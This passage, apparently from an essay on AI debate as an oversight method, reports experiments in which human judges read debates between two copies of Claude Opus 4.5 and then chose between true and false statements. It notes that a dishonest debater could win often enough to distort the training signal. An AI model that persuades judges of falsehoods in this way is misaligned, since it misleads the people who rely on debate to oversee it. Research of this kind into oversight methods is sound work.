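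Carro and colleagues studied beliefs that people hold less strongly. They sorted people by whether they held a true or a false general belief about one of ten scientific and technological topics. One of the false beliefs was that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

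| General belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall improvement was significant, but the larger improvement among people with a false general belief was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In total, 19 judges switched to the truth and 4 switched away from it. In another condition, people read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with two language models. The ratio there was less favourable, with 17% switching to the truth and 13% switching away from it.

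The judges with a false general belief moved from odds of 1:4 for the truth to odds of 4:5, a factor of 3.2. This is close to the invented factor of 3 in the refrigerator example, although it describes a group rather than one person's confidence. Debate can correct many judges and still produce a bad training signal. More than half of these judges chose the false statement after the debate, so developers who rewarded the winner would have rewarded the dishonest debater slightly more often. With only 45 judges, however, the true share choosing correctly could easily be above one half.

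Carro and colleagues also found that people who were less confident before the debate improved by about four percentage points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. Like Rahman and colleagues, they did not try to change how confident people were.

Language models instructed to hold a false belief gave less consistent results. After reading debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% correct to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The models had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

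Neither experiment used an explanation prompt before the debate. Rahman and colleagues had judges write a justification in every session, but only with the final verdict, so its effect can't be separated from the debate's. Carro and colleagues asked only for an answer and a confidence rating each time.

A new study could easily extend their procedure by having a random half of the judges explain both statements before reading the debate. It would need different statements, though, because many of the current ones are about events, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and involve little mechanism to explain. People also answered about half of the questions correctly before any debate, which suggests that most of the truths were unfamiliar rather than counterintuitive.
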